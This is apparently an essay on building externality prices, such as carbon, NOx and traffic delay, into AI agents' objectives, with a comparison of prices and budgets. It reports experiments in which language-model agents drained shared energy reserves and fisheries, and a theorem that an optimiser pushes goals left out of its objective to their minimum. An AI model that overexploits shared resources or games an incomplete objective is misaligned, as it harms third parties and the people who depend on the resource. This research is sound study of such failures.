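An assistant with users everywhere faces very different government carbon prices. In 2026, 87 carbon pricing policies covered just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average of nearly 21 dollars a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026). Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, put Norway's price at 214 dollars a tonne and China's at about 10.

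Some providers might prefer to copy the price in each user's country, since a government chose it. This table compares copying with the residual price, using the EPA's damage estimate of 190 dollars. It treats every public price as a tax that the user pays in full.

| | Public price (dollars a tonne) | Total if the assistant adds the same amount | Residual price | Total with the residual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
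| Norway | 214 | 428 | 0 | 214 |
| Uruguay | 185 | 370 | 5 | 190 |
| Sweden | 150 | 300 | 40 | 190 |
| Germany | 68 | 136 | 122 | 190 |
| China | 10 | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| No carbon price | 0 | 0 | 190 | 190 |

An assistant that copies the national price into its objective doubles the charge where the government already makes people pay for most of the damage, and adds nothing where they pay for none of it. A residual price covers only the damage that people don't already pay for, so it adds little in the first case and the full amount in the second.

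The national figures are too coarse to use for the deduction. They are averages over only the emissions that a country charges for, as Our World in Data (2026) explains. China's scheme covers only about half of its emissions, so a Chinese user may pay 10 dollars a tonne on one purchase and nothing on another. Germany's average includes EU permits, for which the residual price also depends on *f*. The assistant should deduct what the user pays on the specific flight or litre of fuel.

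Most cases don't need much precision. Less than 10% of the world's emissions are priced above 10 dollars a tonne, according to Ritchie and Rosado's data. For the rest, forgetting the deduction would overstate a 190-dollar residual price by about 5% at most, far less than the uncertainty about the damage. Double counting is mainly a problem in Europe and a few other places with high prices.

### Canada's repeal

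Canada charged consumers 80 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide from fuel until Mark Carney's government cut the charge to zero on 1 April 2025. The cut took about 18 cents off a litre of petrol. An assistant that copied the national price would have priced emissions at zero from that day.

The EPA's estimate is about 260 Canadian dollars a tonne, so a residual price would have risen from 180 dollars before the repeal to 260 after it. This is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about democratic legitimacy, because a software company would have restored, as a penalty in its assistant's objective, a charge that an elected government had removed. Canada also returned most of the money to households as rebates, which a penalty term can't do.

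But Canadian voters were deciding what the government should charge them for fuel, which they have a clear right to do. Their claim to decide how much harm to a farmer in Malawi should count is much weaker. The penalty also doesn't change what they pay at the pump, and a provider can let users turn it off. It seems acceptable to keep counting the full damage after a repeal if the provider uses the same published formula in every country and tells users that the price it applies to them has gone up. If a government forbids the penalty, the provider has to comply.

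Residual prices also make the total more stable. When the EU permit price fell from 90 to 64 euros in early 2026, an assistant that copied it would have cut its own price by 29%. With damage at 300 euros and *f* at 1, the residual price would have risen from 210 to 236 euros, and the total would have stayed at 300.

### Which price to use worldwide

The price at the place of emission, where the government can tax the fuel, should determine the deduction but not *p*. Suppose a German user can order a machine part from a German factory that emits 1 tonne or a Chinese factory that emits 2. At national prices, the assistant would subtract 68 dollars for the German part and only 20 for the Chinese one, so it would favour the dirtier factory. This would cause leakage, the movement of harm from a priced channel into one that is not priced. With residual prices, the assistant would subtract 122 dollars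 for the German part and 360 for the Chinese one. The EU is introducing a border charge on the carbon in some imports, and the assistant should deduct that too where it applies.

A price from the provider's home country would be the same for all users, but it has few other advantages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies and the US has no national carbon price, so their assistants would use a price of zero. A provider in Norway would apply a price of 214 dollars to users in countries whose voters had no say in Norwegian taxes. A provider could also lower its price by moving its legal headquarters, which is much easier than reducing harm.

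One global damage figure avoids these problems. A victim's losses count the same whoever causes them, and nobody can lower the figure by moving a factory or an office. Its weakness is that it is less fair to poorer users, for whom 190 dollars is a much larger sacrifice.

One answer is a price floor that depends on a country's income. In 2021, staff at the International Monetary Fund proposed that large emitters charge at least 75 dollars a tonne in rich countries, 50 in middle-income countries and 25 in poorer ones. An assistant could top up the public price to that floor, which would add 7 dollars a tonne in Germany and 40 in China. Governments might find this easier to accept because some of them already charge close to these amounts.

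The floors are too low for an assistant, though, since even the highest is well under half of the EPA's estimate. The gaps between groups are also hard to justify. If people in one country earn a tenth as much as people in another, an *η* of 1 implies a tenth of the price, but the lowest floor is a third of the highest. And if a country grew slightly richer and changed groups, its price would jump by half or even double.

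Converting one damage figure to each country's average income has the same effect without the jumps. A country might have a converted price of 88 euros a tonne, a quarter of Germany's. If it has its own carbon tax of 30 euros and spends the revenue at home, the residual price there is 58 euros. This method seems the best option for personal assistants because it counts harm to every victim, puts a smaller burden on poorer users and subtracts what governments already charge.

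One loophole remains, because a German company could book its flights through an office in a poorer country, where the assistant would apply a quarter of the German price. A provider could prevent this by reserving the lower prices for personal accounts and applying the German price to every business. Small firms in poor countries would then face a price meant for much richer ones, so the provider might exempt businesses below a certain turnover, since a large airline customer couldn't easily pretend to be that small.

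## Europe's diesel cars and the harm left unpriced

A correct carbon price can still do damage if cutting carbon increases another harm that has no price. Many European countries had this problem when they taxed cars based on CO2 emissions. A diesel car emits about 20% less CO2 than an otherwise identical petrol car but more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's lungs and help form fine particles and ozone. The taxes covered CO2 but not NOx, so buyers switched to diesel. This evidence concerns taxes on people and applies to penalties inside an assistant only by analogy.

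### How CO2 taxes sold diesel cars

In July 2008 Ireland began taxing cars by their rated CO2 per kilometre instead of their engine size. Petrov and Ryan (2019), in *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices*, used the UK to estimate what Irish buyers would have done without the reform. They found that it cut the average CO2 rating of new cars by 8 to 11 grams per kilometre. Using 49 million registrations from the two countries, they also estimated that it raised diesel's share of new cars by 18 to 29 percentage points, depending on how they separated its effect from that of later policy changes. The UK is an imperfect comparison because it had based its own car tax on CO2 since 2001, but Ireland's diesel share jumped as soon as the reform began, which is hard to explain any other way. Ciccone (2018) found that a similar reform in Norway cut new cars' CO2 by about 7.5 grams per kilometre,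 partly because buyers chose more diesels.

Linn (2016), in *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies*, estimated how buyers in nine European countries responded to taxes and fuel costs between 2002 and 2010. He then simulated a tax on each car's CO2 rating and a tax on the carbon in fuel, each set to cut the average CO2 rating of new cars by the same amount.

| Change in new cars | Tax on the car's CO2 rating | Tax on the carbon in fuel |
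|---|---|---|
| Average CO2 per kilometre | −1.0% | −1.0% |
| Diesel share (percentage points) | +3.6 | +0.4 |
| Average NOx per kilometre | +3.6% | +0.4% |

Linn didn't put a dollar value on either pollutant, but his results imply a break-even point. At 190 dollars a tonne of CO2, the extra NOx caused by the car tax would cancel out the climate benefit if each kilogram of NOx did about 73 dollars of damage. That assumes cars met their legal limits on the road, but diesels exceeded theirs by a wide margin. If they emitted four times the limit, the break-even point would be 13 dollars a kilogram.

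*The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* found that diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests in the United States harmed the health of infants and children. Where these cars raised total car exhaust by 10%, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9% and acute asthma attacks among children by 8%. CE Delft (2018), a Dutch consultancy, put the cost of air pollution from road traffic in the EU at 66.7 billion euros in 2016, with 83% of it from diesel vehicles. CO2-based taxes account for only part of the diesel cost, because many of those vehicles would have been diesels anyway. T&E also blames lax NOx limits and weak testing, and most countries taxed diesel fuel less than petrol.

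Two studies of France added up costs and benefits in euros. In 2008 France began paying buyers of low-CO2 cars up to 1,000 euros and charging buyers of high-CO2 cars up to 2,600. *Winners and Losers* (Durrmeyer, 2019) estimated that average CO2 per kilometre from new cars fell by 1.6%. But total emissions rose because people bought more new cars and chose more diesels, which they drive further. Emissions of local pollutants rose by 2.2% to 2.8%. Durrmeyer still found a net gain of 124 million euros for 2008, but consumers lost 36 million after paying for the scheme, so the gain seems to have come from carmakers' profits.

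Teusch and Braathen (2019), in the OECD working paper *Are environmental tax policies beneficial*, found that the 2008 cars would save 4.8 million tonnes of CO2 over 15 years of driving. At their price of 60 euros a tonne, that is worth 288 million euros before discounting. They concluded that the scheme's other effects, including lost tax revenue and the congestion, accidents and pollution from extra driving, outweighed the climate benefit. A carbon price of 190 dollars a tonne would triple that benefit and might reverse the conclusion. On the other hand, they left out the harm from switching to diesel, because they assumed that the new cars polluted the air as much per kilometre as the existing fleet.

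### When a partial penalty makes things worse

Suppose a shop asks its assistant to hire a van for a month. The assistant prices CO2 but not NOx. These figures are invented.

| Dollars | Petrol van | Diesel van |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the shop | 100 | 98 |
| Damage from CO2 | 25 | 20 |
| Damage from NOx | 2 | 10 |
| Score with no penalty | 100 | 98 |
| Score with only CO2 priced | 75 | 78 |
| Score with both harms priced | 73 | 68 |

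Compared with the petrol van, the diesel van saves 5 dollars of priced harm but adds 8 dollars of unpriced harm. The assistant would hire the petrol van without the carbon price, but the carbon price makes it hire the diesel. This leaves the shop 2 dollars worse off and other people 3 dollars worse off.

More generally, let *c* be what a switch costs the user, *s* the priced harm it saves and *u* the unpriced harm it adds, all in dollars. The penalty causes the switch when *c* is between 0 and *s*. The switch makes matters worse when

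$$u > s - c$$

Here *s* − *c* is 3 dollars, so even 4 dollars of extra NOx damage would have made the diesel van the wrong choice, although total harm to other people would have fallen by a dollar.

Across many users, the penalty does more harm than good if these losses exceed the gains from other switches. If *s* is $5 for everyone and *c* is spread evenly between $0 and $5, the average switch costs the user $2.50. The penalty is then worse than no penalty if *u* is above $2.50, which is half of the harm each switch avoids.

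This is an example of the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. Charging the full marginal damage for CO2 is right if every other harm has the right price too. If NOx has no price, the best carbon price is

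$$p = D_1 - k D_2$$

where *D₁* is the damage from a tonne of CO2, *D₂* is the damage from a kilogram of NOx, and *k* is the number of kilograms of NOx added for each tonne of CO2 avoided. In Linn's simulated car tax, *k* is about 2.6. If a kilogram of NOx does 20 dollars of damage, the best carbon price for choosing a car falls from 190 dollars a tonne to 138. If real diesels emit four times their limit, *k* is about 14 and the best price is zero.

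### When the unpriced harm falls too

The same formula supports a defence of partial prices. If avoiding CO2 also reduces NOx, *k* is negative, and the best carbon price is higher than the damage from carbon alone. A carbon price that leaves out NOx is then too low, but it still reduces both pollutants.

Germany raised its fuel taxes in 1999. In *Fuel Taxation and Environmental Externalities*, Basaglia, Behr and Drupp (2025) compared German regions with a weighted mix of other European regions that approximated Germany without the reform. They found that transport emissions of CO2 and air pollutants all fell by more than 10% a year on average. They value the avoided damage at over 100 billion euros, two-thirds of it from the health benefits of cleaner air. At that ratio, a price on carbon alone would have to be about three times the climate damage to reflect the whole benefit. An earlier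 version, *De-fueling externalities* (2023), found that switching from petrol to diesel strongly affected the balance between climate and health benefits, so even a fuel tax doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

Ireland's experience suggests that which choice a price affects matters as much as which harm it covers. The OECD's *An assessment of the social costs and benefits of vehicle tax reform* concluded that the extra diesels reduced the benefits of Ireland's 2008 car tax. But *Co-benefits of the Irish carbon tax and the European Emissions Trading System* (2025) used a model of the Irish economy and found that pricing carbon can also cut air pollution. A fuel tax gives people a reason to drive less, which reduces every harm from driving, while a tax on a car's CO2 rating encourages them to buy cars that are cheaper to drive. By analogy, an assistant that prices only carbon will probably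 do some good when it helps a user choose between driving and taking the train, but it may do harm when it helps her choose between a petrol car and a diesel.

### Traffic on Leonia's side streets

Leakage can also move harm to other people without changing its type. For decades, some drivers had avoided jams near the George Washington Bridge by cutting through Leonia, New Jersey, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). Navigation apps then showed the shortcut to other drivers. The town had about 9,200 residents and 18 police officers, and more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from a single highway exit, according to KSL's *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets*. One resident told CBS News that she sometimes needed 10 or 15 minutes to get out of her driveway.

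The apps put no price on other people's delay. Pricing only highway delay would have made things worse for Leonia by giving the apps another reason to send cars off the highway. Pricing delay to all moving traffic would still leave out the resident waiting in her driveway, the noise and the danger to children. Google's ten-city experiment reduced the risk of diverting cars onto local streets by favouring alternative routes on similar types of road.

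Traffic doesn't always move in this direction. When *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* simulated Milan with every driver following one app, traffic shifted towards highways and the outskirts. A provider can't assume that the side effects it finds in one city will recur in another.

### What happens to goals an AI system leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit something people care about. Its model describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, such as clean air and short journeys. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The agent's objective rewards some attributes and ignores the rest.

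If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can get a higher score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources for something in its objective.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being. The total value is their sum. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system raises each to about 7.1 and reduces variety and well-being to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

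The loss in this example is limited because the attributes can't fall below zero. For the total to fall without limit, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Changing the world too far in any direction must also become impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this, since each further gain in revenue is then worth less relative to what the system gives up for it. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and the agent keeps optimising until it can gain no more.

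An assistant that picks one van from a list of ten is far from meeting these conditions, because the worst it can do is pick the dirtiest van. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can create new options or to a provider that keeps retraining on the same incomplete objective. Carmakers faced a similar incentive. They could design cars to do well on the CO2 rating and the official NOx test, and some programmed their diesels to pollute more outside the test.

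### Possible remedies

A provider can set a single price for harms that tend to rise and fall together. For example, one charge per kilometre can cover CO2, NOx, noise and accidents. Even a rough estimate helps. If the assistant had priced the vans' NOx at half its true damage, it would have scored the petrol van at 74 and the diesel at 73 and made the right choice. Ireland later added a NOx charge to its car tax, although the OECD has asked the government to check whether the charge reflects the social cost.

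A single price per kilometre for all diesels would give the assistant no reason to avoid the dirtiest ones, and the cheating cars in the United States emitted up to 150 times as much as petrol cars. It's better to price each harm separately where data exist and use a bundled price where they don't.

A provider can also constrain unpriced harm, for example by refusing any option that adds more than a set amount of NOx. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. A strict version of this constraint would reject an option that saved 100 dollars of CO2 damage but added one cent of noise damage. Leonia imposed a looser constraint in 2018 when it closed 60 side streets to most non-residents at rush hour (BTPM 2018). Europe's NOx limits were also constraints, but they allowed diesels three times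 as much as petrol cars and relied on tests that didn't reflect real driving. Constraints seem most useful for severe harms that can be measured reliably.

Limiting how hard the assistant optimises helps if the unpriced harm is smaller than the priced harm saved. Suppose 100 users could each save 5 dollars of priced harm by switching, but would add 1.50 dollars of unpriced harm, and their own costs of switching are spread evenly between 0 and 5 dollars. At the full penalty, all of them switch and the net gain is 100 dollars. If the provider reduces the penalty to 3.50 dollars, only the 70 with the lowest costs switch, and the gain rises to about 122 dollars. But if a switch adds 8 dollars of unpriced harm, as with the vans, a lower penalty only reduces the number of bad choices. The provider has to price the unpriced harm or drop the penalty for that choice.

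All of these remedies require someone to notice the missing harm, which is the purpose of an audit. The provider could switch the penalty on for a random group of users and compare their choices with everyone else's. It should look for changes in what people buy and where they go, because these appear long before any effect on health. Ireland's registration data showed the move to diesel almost immediately, while asthma statistics would have taken much longer to show the harm. The provider should also ask people who don't use the assistant, since Leonia's residents knew about the traffic without app data.

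Audits have to keep pace with the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the objective can guarantee improvement, provided that the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough between updates. Ireland took more than a decade to add a charge for NOx. A provider whose assistants make millions of choices a day should audit a new penalty within weeks, and should first apply it to a small share of users so that a mistake like the diesel one does limited harm.

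## Prices or a total budget for AI agents sharing an energy reserve

A tonne of CO2 does almost the same damage whether or not somebody else has just emitted one. But each unit that one user takes from a shared stock, such as a fishery or a communal battery, makes the remaining units more valuable to everyone else. A price that is right when the stock is half full will be too low when it is nearly empty. The alternative to setting a price is to limit the total that all users together may take.

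*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language models would conserve a shared stock without a price or limit on its use. The models drained the stock when it was scarce.

### Four agents and one reserve

Each run had four agents, all copies of the same model. Each agent managed the electricity of one customer that generated its own power. During the day, the customer had 7.25 kWh to spare, which the agent could store in a private battery or give to the shared reserve. At night, the customer needed 10 kWh, but the agent could reduce this by up to 3 kWh by switching things off. The agent could request whatever the private battery didn't cover, normally 2.75 kWh, from the reserve. Expensive grid power made up any remaining shortage.

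The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted and warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone. The agents could see the reserve's level and its expected inflow, but they couldn't communicate, and they didn't know that the run would stop after 24 rounds.

The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. Each day a renewable source added

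$$r\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where *S* is the amount in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* sets how fast it refills. The inflow is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and highest when it is half full. The researchers held the group's demand at 11 kWh a night and changed *r*, so that the highest possible inflow ranged from 13.75 kWh down to 9.17. They ran each model ten times in each condition.

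The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over the run. A score of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and a score of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Model | Demand equal to peak inflow | Demand 10% above | Demand 20% above | 20% above, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
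| Grok-4.3 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

When demand was 20% above the peak inflow and the models reasoned little, 29 of the 30 groups emptied the reserve almost completely, on average between rounds 14 and 20. At least 93% of their grid purchases came in the second half of the run. More reasoning helped Gemini a great deal but not the other two models. A reserve that refilled faster didn't help when the researchers raised demand to match.

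The groups could have avoided this by using slightly less energy. Even in the scarcest condition, demand exceeded the peak inflow by only about 2 kWh a night, so each agent needed to cut its use by roughly half a kilowatt-hour. Once the reserve was empty, it received no inflow, and the group went without all 11 kWh of its demand every night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish agents would do if each followed one fixed strategy. These agents preserve the reserve if they value the next round's electricity at 95% of this round's, but drain it about as deeply as Grok did if they value it at 90%. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, since selfish agents that valued their own future enough would have held back. The models acted as if they were impatient, although poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the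 same behavior. The study didn't test any remedy, so it can't show whether a price or a limit would have worked.

### The scarcity value of a kilowatt-hour

The cost of taking a unit from a stock now is the value of having it later. In this reserve, a kilowatt-hour left behind tonight also changes tomorrow's inflow. If we ignore wear on the reserve, differentiating the inflow formula shows that by tomorrow night it becomes

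$$1 + r\left(1-\frac{2S}{K}\right)$$

kilowatt-hours. In the scarcest condition *r* is 0.611. One kilowatt-hour left in a half-full reserve is still one kilowatt-hour the next night. Left in a reserve of 20 kWh it becomes 1.20, and in a reserve of 10 kWh it becomes 1.41.

Suppose grid power costs 30 cents per kWh, the reserve is down to 20 kWh, and the group expects to run short tomorrow. An agent that takes one more kWh tonight saves its user 30 cents but costs the group 36 cents tomorrow. If the four users share that loss equally, 9 cents fall on the agent's user and 27 on the others. The penalty term should be 27 cents, because the user's 9 cents belong in *B(a)*. An agent that counts both amounts will leave the energy in the reserve. But an agent that ignores its user's loss tomorrow compares a gain of 30 cents with a penalty of 27 and takes the energy. A price that covers only the harm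 to other people is therefore too low for an agent that neglects its own user's future.

Holding back can also waste energy. A kilowatt-hour left in a full reserve adds only 0.39 kilowatt-hours to the next night's supply, because it takes up room that new energy would have filled. When the reserve is full, the right price for using energy is zero.

### Other experiments with shared resources

Language models had struggled with this problem in an earlier test, GovSim. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, had five agents fish from a lake that held up to 100 tons. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that maximum, so the group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. The researchers also tried a shared pasture and a polluted river with the same mathematics. Most of the models, all now old, ruined the resource within a few months. The best, GPT-4o, kept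 it going for a full year in 53% of runs. A 2025 replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results.

Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, and asking them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did helped the resource last longer. Information about the resource may also help. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents depleted a shared biosphere less when they knew its current state. But the agents in the energy experiment could see the reserve's level every round and still emptied it.

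The problem gets worse in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for sharing a renewable resource, under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instructions earned more. Users in groups of 4 ended up at 91% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, while those in groups of 64 ended up at 15%. An agent that holds back in a group of 64 bears the whole loss but gets only a small share of the benefit. The simulation left out habit and the cost of switching, so it suggests the direction of the pressure on users but doesn't forecast what they will do.

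Agents can also use too little of a resource. In November 2026, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari) described nine agents, each with one job left to run. One server could take six jobs and another two, so the group could finish eight. When the agents learned that the larger server was working again, four of the five models sent nearly every job there, finishing about six jobs and leaving the smaller server idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to the smaller server and finished fewer than five.

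These agents had identical information and mostly made the same choice, like the simulated drivers who jammed one road. In two of the four models tested this way, giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction about how to use it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs. Giving all nine the same number didn't have this effect. A provider that runs all the agents could instead assign seven to one server and two to the other.

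### How a budget implies a price

A provider that doesn't know how much damage each unit does may still be willing to set a harm budget. Baumol and Oates (1971) proposed something similar for pollution in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*. They thought taxes equal to marginal damage were rarely feasible, so they suggested choosing an acceptable standard and then finding the price that achieves it.

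Suppose each assistant *i* chooses an action *a_i*, and the provider wants the greatest total benefit without letting total harm exceed *H*:

$$\max \sum_i B_i(a_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i h_i(a_i) \le H$$

The usual method is to subtract a multiplier *λ* times any harm above the limit, which gives

$$\sum_i \big[B_i(a_i) - \lambda\, h_i(a_i)\big] + \lambda H$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the assistants do, so each assistant can maximise its own bracket without knowing about the others. Each bracket is the assistant's ordinary objective with a penalty term, and *λ* is the internal price.

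If the assistants' choices at that price use exactly *H*, no other choices within the budget can produce more benefit. Any alternative would score no higher after the penalty, and its penalty would be no larger because it does no more harm, so its benefit can't be higher. The multiplier is also the budget's shadow price.

The provider doesn't have to know *λ* in advance. It can start with any price and adjust it after each round:

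$$p_{t+1} = \max\big\{0,\; p_t + \alpha\,(U_t - H)\big\}$$

Here *U_t* is the total use in round *t*, and *α* is the size of the adjustment. The price rises when use exceeds the budget and falls when use is below it.

Suppose three users each request one unit in every round. The requests are worth 10, 6 and 3 dollars, and the budget is two units per round. The provider starts the price at zero, then raises it by 2 dollars for each unit above the budget and lowers it by 2 dollars for each unit below.

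| Round | Price (dollars) | Requests that go ahead | Units used | Change in price (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10, 6 and 3 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 10, 6 and 3 | 3 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 and 6 | 2 | 0 |

The price settles at 4 dollars, but any price between 3 and 6 dollars would give the same result. Allowing one more unit would add 3 dollars of benefit, and allowing one fewer would lose 6 dollars.

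With an adjustment of 8 dollars, the price would never settle. It would jump from 0 to 8, only the 10-dollar request would go ahead, and the price would fall back to 0. Martin Weitzman noted in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that finding the right price takes too long if the steps are too small, and that the process never converges if they are too large.

A price also can't ration capacity among identical users. If all three requests were worth 5 dollars, a price of 4 dollars would admit all of them and a price of 6 dollars would admit none. The energy reserve has the same problem, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' calculations treat switching off a kilowatt-hour of use as half as bad as buying one from the grid. Agents with those values would request all 11 kWh at any price below half the grid price, and nothing at any price above it. A reserve can absorb such swings, because the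 group could draw its full 11 kWh on about five nights out of six and nothing on the sixth. A road or a server can't store unused capacity for later, so the provider would have to divide the places among users directly.

Agents can also set the price by bidding. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a mechanism in which each agent's share of a fixed capacity is proportional to its bid, and the price is the sum of the bids divided by the capacity. If three agents bid 6, 3 and 1 dollars for 20 kWh, the price is 50 cents per kWh and they get 12, 6 and 2 kWh. This always allocates exactly the available amount. Agents may bid less than the energy is worth to them to keep the price down, but in theory the group loses at most a quarter of the possible benefit as a result.

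### Weitzman's rule for choosing between a price and a limit

If a provider knew exactly how much its users valued each unit, it could get the same result with a price or a limit. Weitzman asked which works better when the provider has to choose before it knows those values. It then can't be sure how much users will consume in total under a fixed price, or how much benefit they will give up to stay within a fixed limit. His example was a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, so ordering the planes would be better.

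Suppose a provider expects users to take 10 units at a price of 10 dollars, which is also the marginal damage at that level. Each further unit is worth 1 dollar less to users than the one before. If every unit turns out to be worth 4 dollars more than expected, use rises to 14 units under the fixed price but stays at 10 under a fixed limit. The better choice depends on how quickly marginal damage rises.

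| Rise in marginal damage per extra unit (dollars) | Best level of use | Loss with the fixed price (dollars) | Loss with the fixed limit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 18 | 2 |

The losses are the same if demand is 4 dollars weaker than expected. In general, the expected advantage of a price over a limit is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(c-b)}{2c^2}$$

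where *σ²* is the variance of the error about demand, *b* is how fast marginal damage rises with each unit, and *c* is how fast the value of a unit to users falls. A price is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a limit is better when *b* is larger.

Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that this uncertainty hurts both instruments equally if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about demand. The wide range of estimates for the social cost of carbon is therefore no reason to prefer a carbon budget to a carbon price.

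### A climate tonne, a nearly full road and a failing fishery

For CO2, a price is clearly better than a budget. Even a large provider's emissions barely change the damage from the next tonne, so *b* is almost zero. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price on greenhouse gases yields several times the expected net benefit of a limit. With an annual carbon budget, an assistant might reject a valuable trip in December after approving a trivial one in January, though a tonne does the same damage in both months.

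On a nearly full road, *b* is large. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, 10% more traffic raises the delay one more car causes others by 46%. This favours a limit on how many cars a provider sends, unless drivers have no good alternative. In that case *c* is large too, and a limit could turn away people who badly need to get through.

Weitzman's comparison assumes that the price stays fixed for a while. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that a price is better than a limit if it can follow the damage, either because it rises with use according to a published schedule or because the authority can adjust it quickly. A navigation company with live traffic data can do this, as long as it doesn't reroute all its users at once.

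Near a collapse, a small overshoot can do a lot of damage. GovSim's lake has a sharp threshold even when it is full. Taking up to 50 tons in a month doesn't reduce the next month's stock, because the remaining fish double back to 100 tons. Each further ton taken leaves two fewer tons the next month. If the provider sets a fixed price slightly too low, the catch can exceed 50 tons and start a decline, which a limit of 50 tons would prevent.

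The argument for a limit is weaker when nobody knows how many fish there are. A quota based on an overestimate can let boats take most of the remaining stock. According to Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), Weitzman showed in 2002 that a tax does better than catch quotas in this case because it can ensure enough fish escape. As fish become scarce, each one costs more to catch, so with the right tax, boats stop fishing while enough are left.

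That safeguard doesn't exist in the energy reserve, where a kilowatt-hour is as easy to draw when 5 kWh remain as when 50 do. But everyone can see the reserve's level, so the operator can set a reliable limit. In the scarcest condition, a cap of about 2.2 kWh per agent per night would have kept the reserve near half full. A price that rose steeply as the reserve emptied might also work, but it would be hard to set for impatient agents with identical needs.

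### Running a budget across many users

With a fixed price, a user knows how much of her benefit the assistant will give up to avoid a unit of harm, but the provider doesn't know the total harm in advance. A budget lets the provider know the maximum harm its assistants will do, but the price can change from week to week. A user planning a purchase for next month may care more about a predictable price, while people who depend on a fragile stock care more about the total.

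A budget can also favour whoever asks first. Suppose the three requests from the earlier example arrive in the order 3, 6 and 10 dollars. If the provider accepts requests until the budget is used up, it accepts the first two, for a benefit of 9 dollars, and rejects the most valuable. With a price of 4 dollars from the start, it would reject the first request and accept the other two, for a benefit of 16 dollars. So even a provider with a fixed budget should forecast the shadow price and charge it from the first day. If the forecast is wrong, the provider can correct the price gradually, which is still fairer to late users than refusing them.

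Another option is to let the provider carry unused budget into the next period or borrow from that period's budget. Weitzman's 2018 model suggests that this is never the best choice, because either a fixed price or a fixed limit always does better. But his model leaves out stocks that regrow, such as the energy reserve, where saving units makes sense when the stock is low but is wasteful when it is nearly full.

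A budget requires the provider to count harm across all its assistants quickly enough to stop them before they exceed it. That is easy for kilowatt-hours drawn from one metered reserve but hard for noise or pollution across thousands of towns. An assistant with a fixed price needs only an estimate of the harm from its own action. An adjustable price has less of this advantage, because the provider has to know the total harm to adjust the price.

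Companies have usually allocated their own resources directly. Weitzman wrote in 1974 that they almost never set an internal price and let their divisions respond to it, and he mentioned that Ford and General Motors had tried this and given up. This is mild evidence that budgets are easier to manage inside one organisation, although a company has far fewer divisions than a provider has users.

### Rivals and tradable limits

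A provider's budget for its own assistants may achieve nothing if rivals use the energy those assistants leave. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concludes that voluntary restraint doesn't solve the problem, because less careful agents soon take more than careful ones. It recommends that whoever runs the shared system enforce prices, quotas or rationing. It also suggests automatic cut-offs when total use passes a threshold that the operator keeps secret so that agents can't exploit it.

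How much rivals take depends on how much they want. A fishing boat can usually sell another ton, so it may catch whatever a careful boat leaves. In the energy reserve, no agent can request more than it needs that night, so most of what one agent saves stays in the reserve. A single careful agent could have preserved the reserve for all four by cutting its use by about 2 kWh a night, but its user would have made the whole sacrifice.

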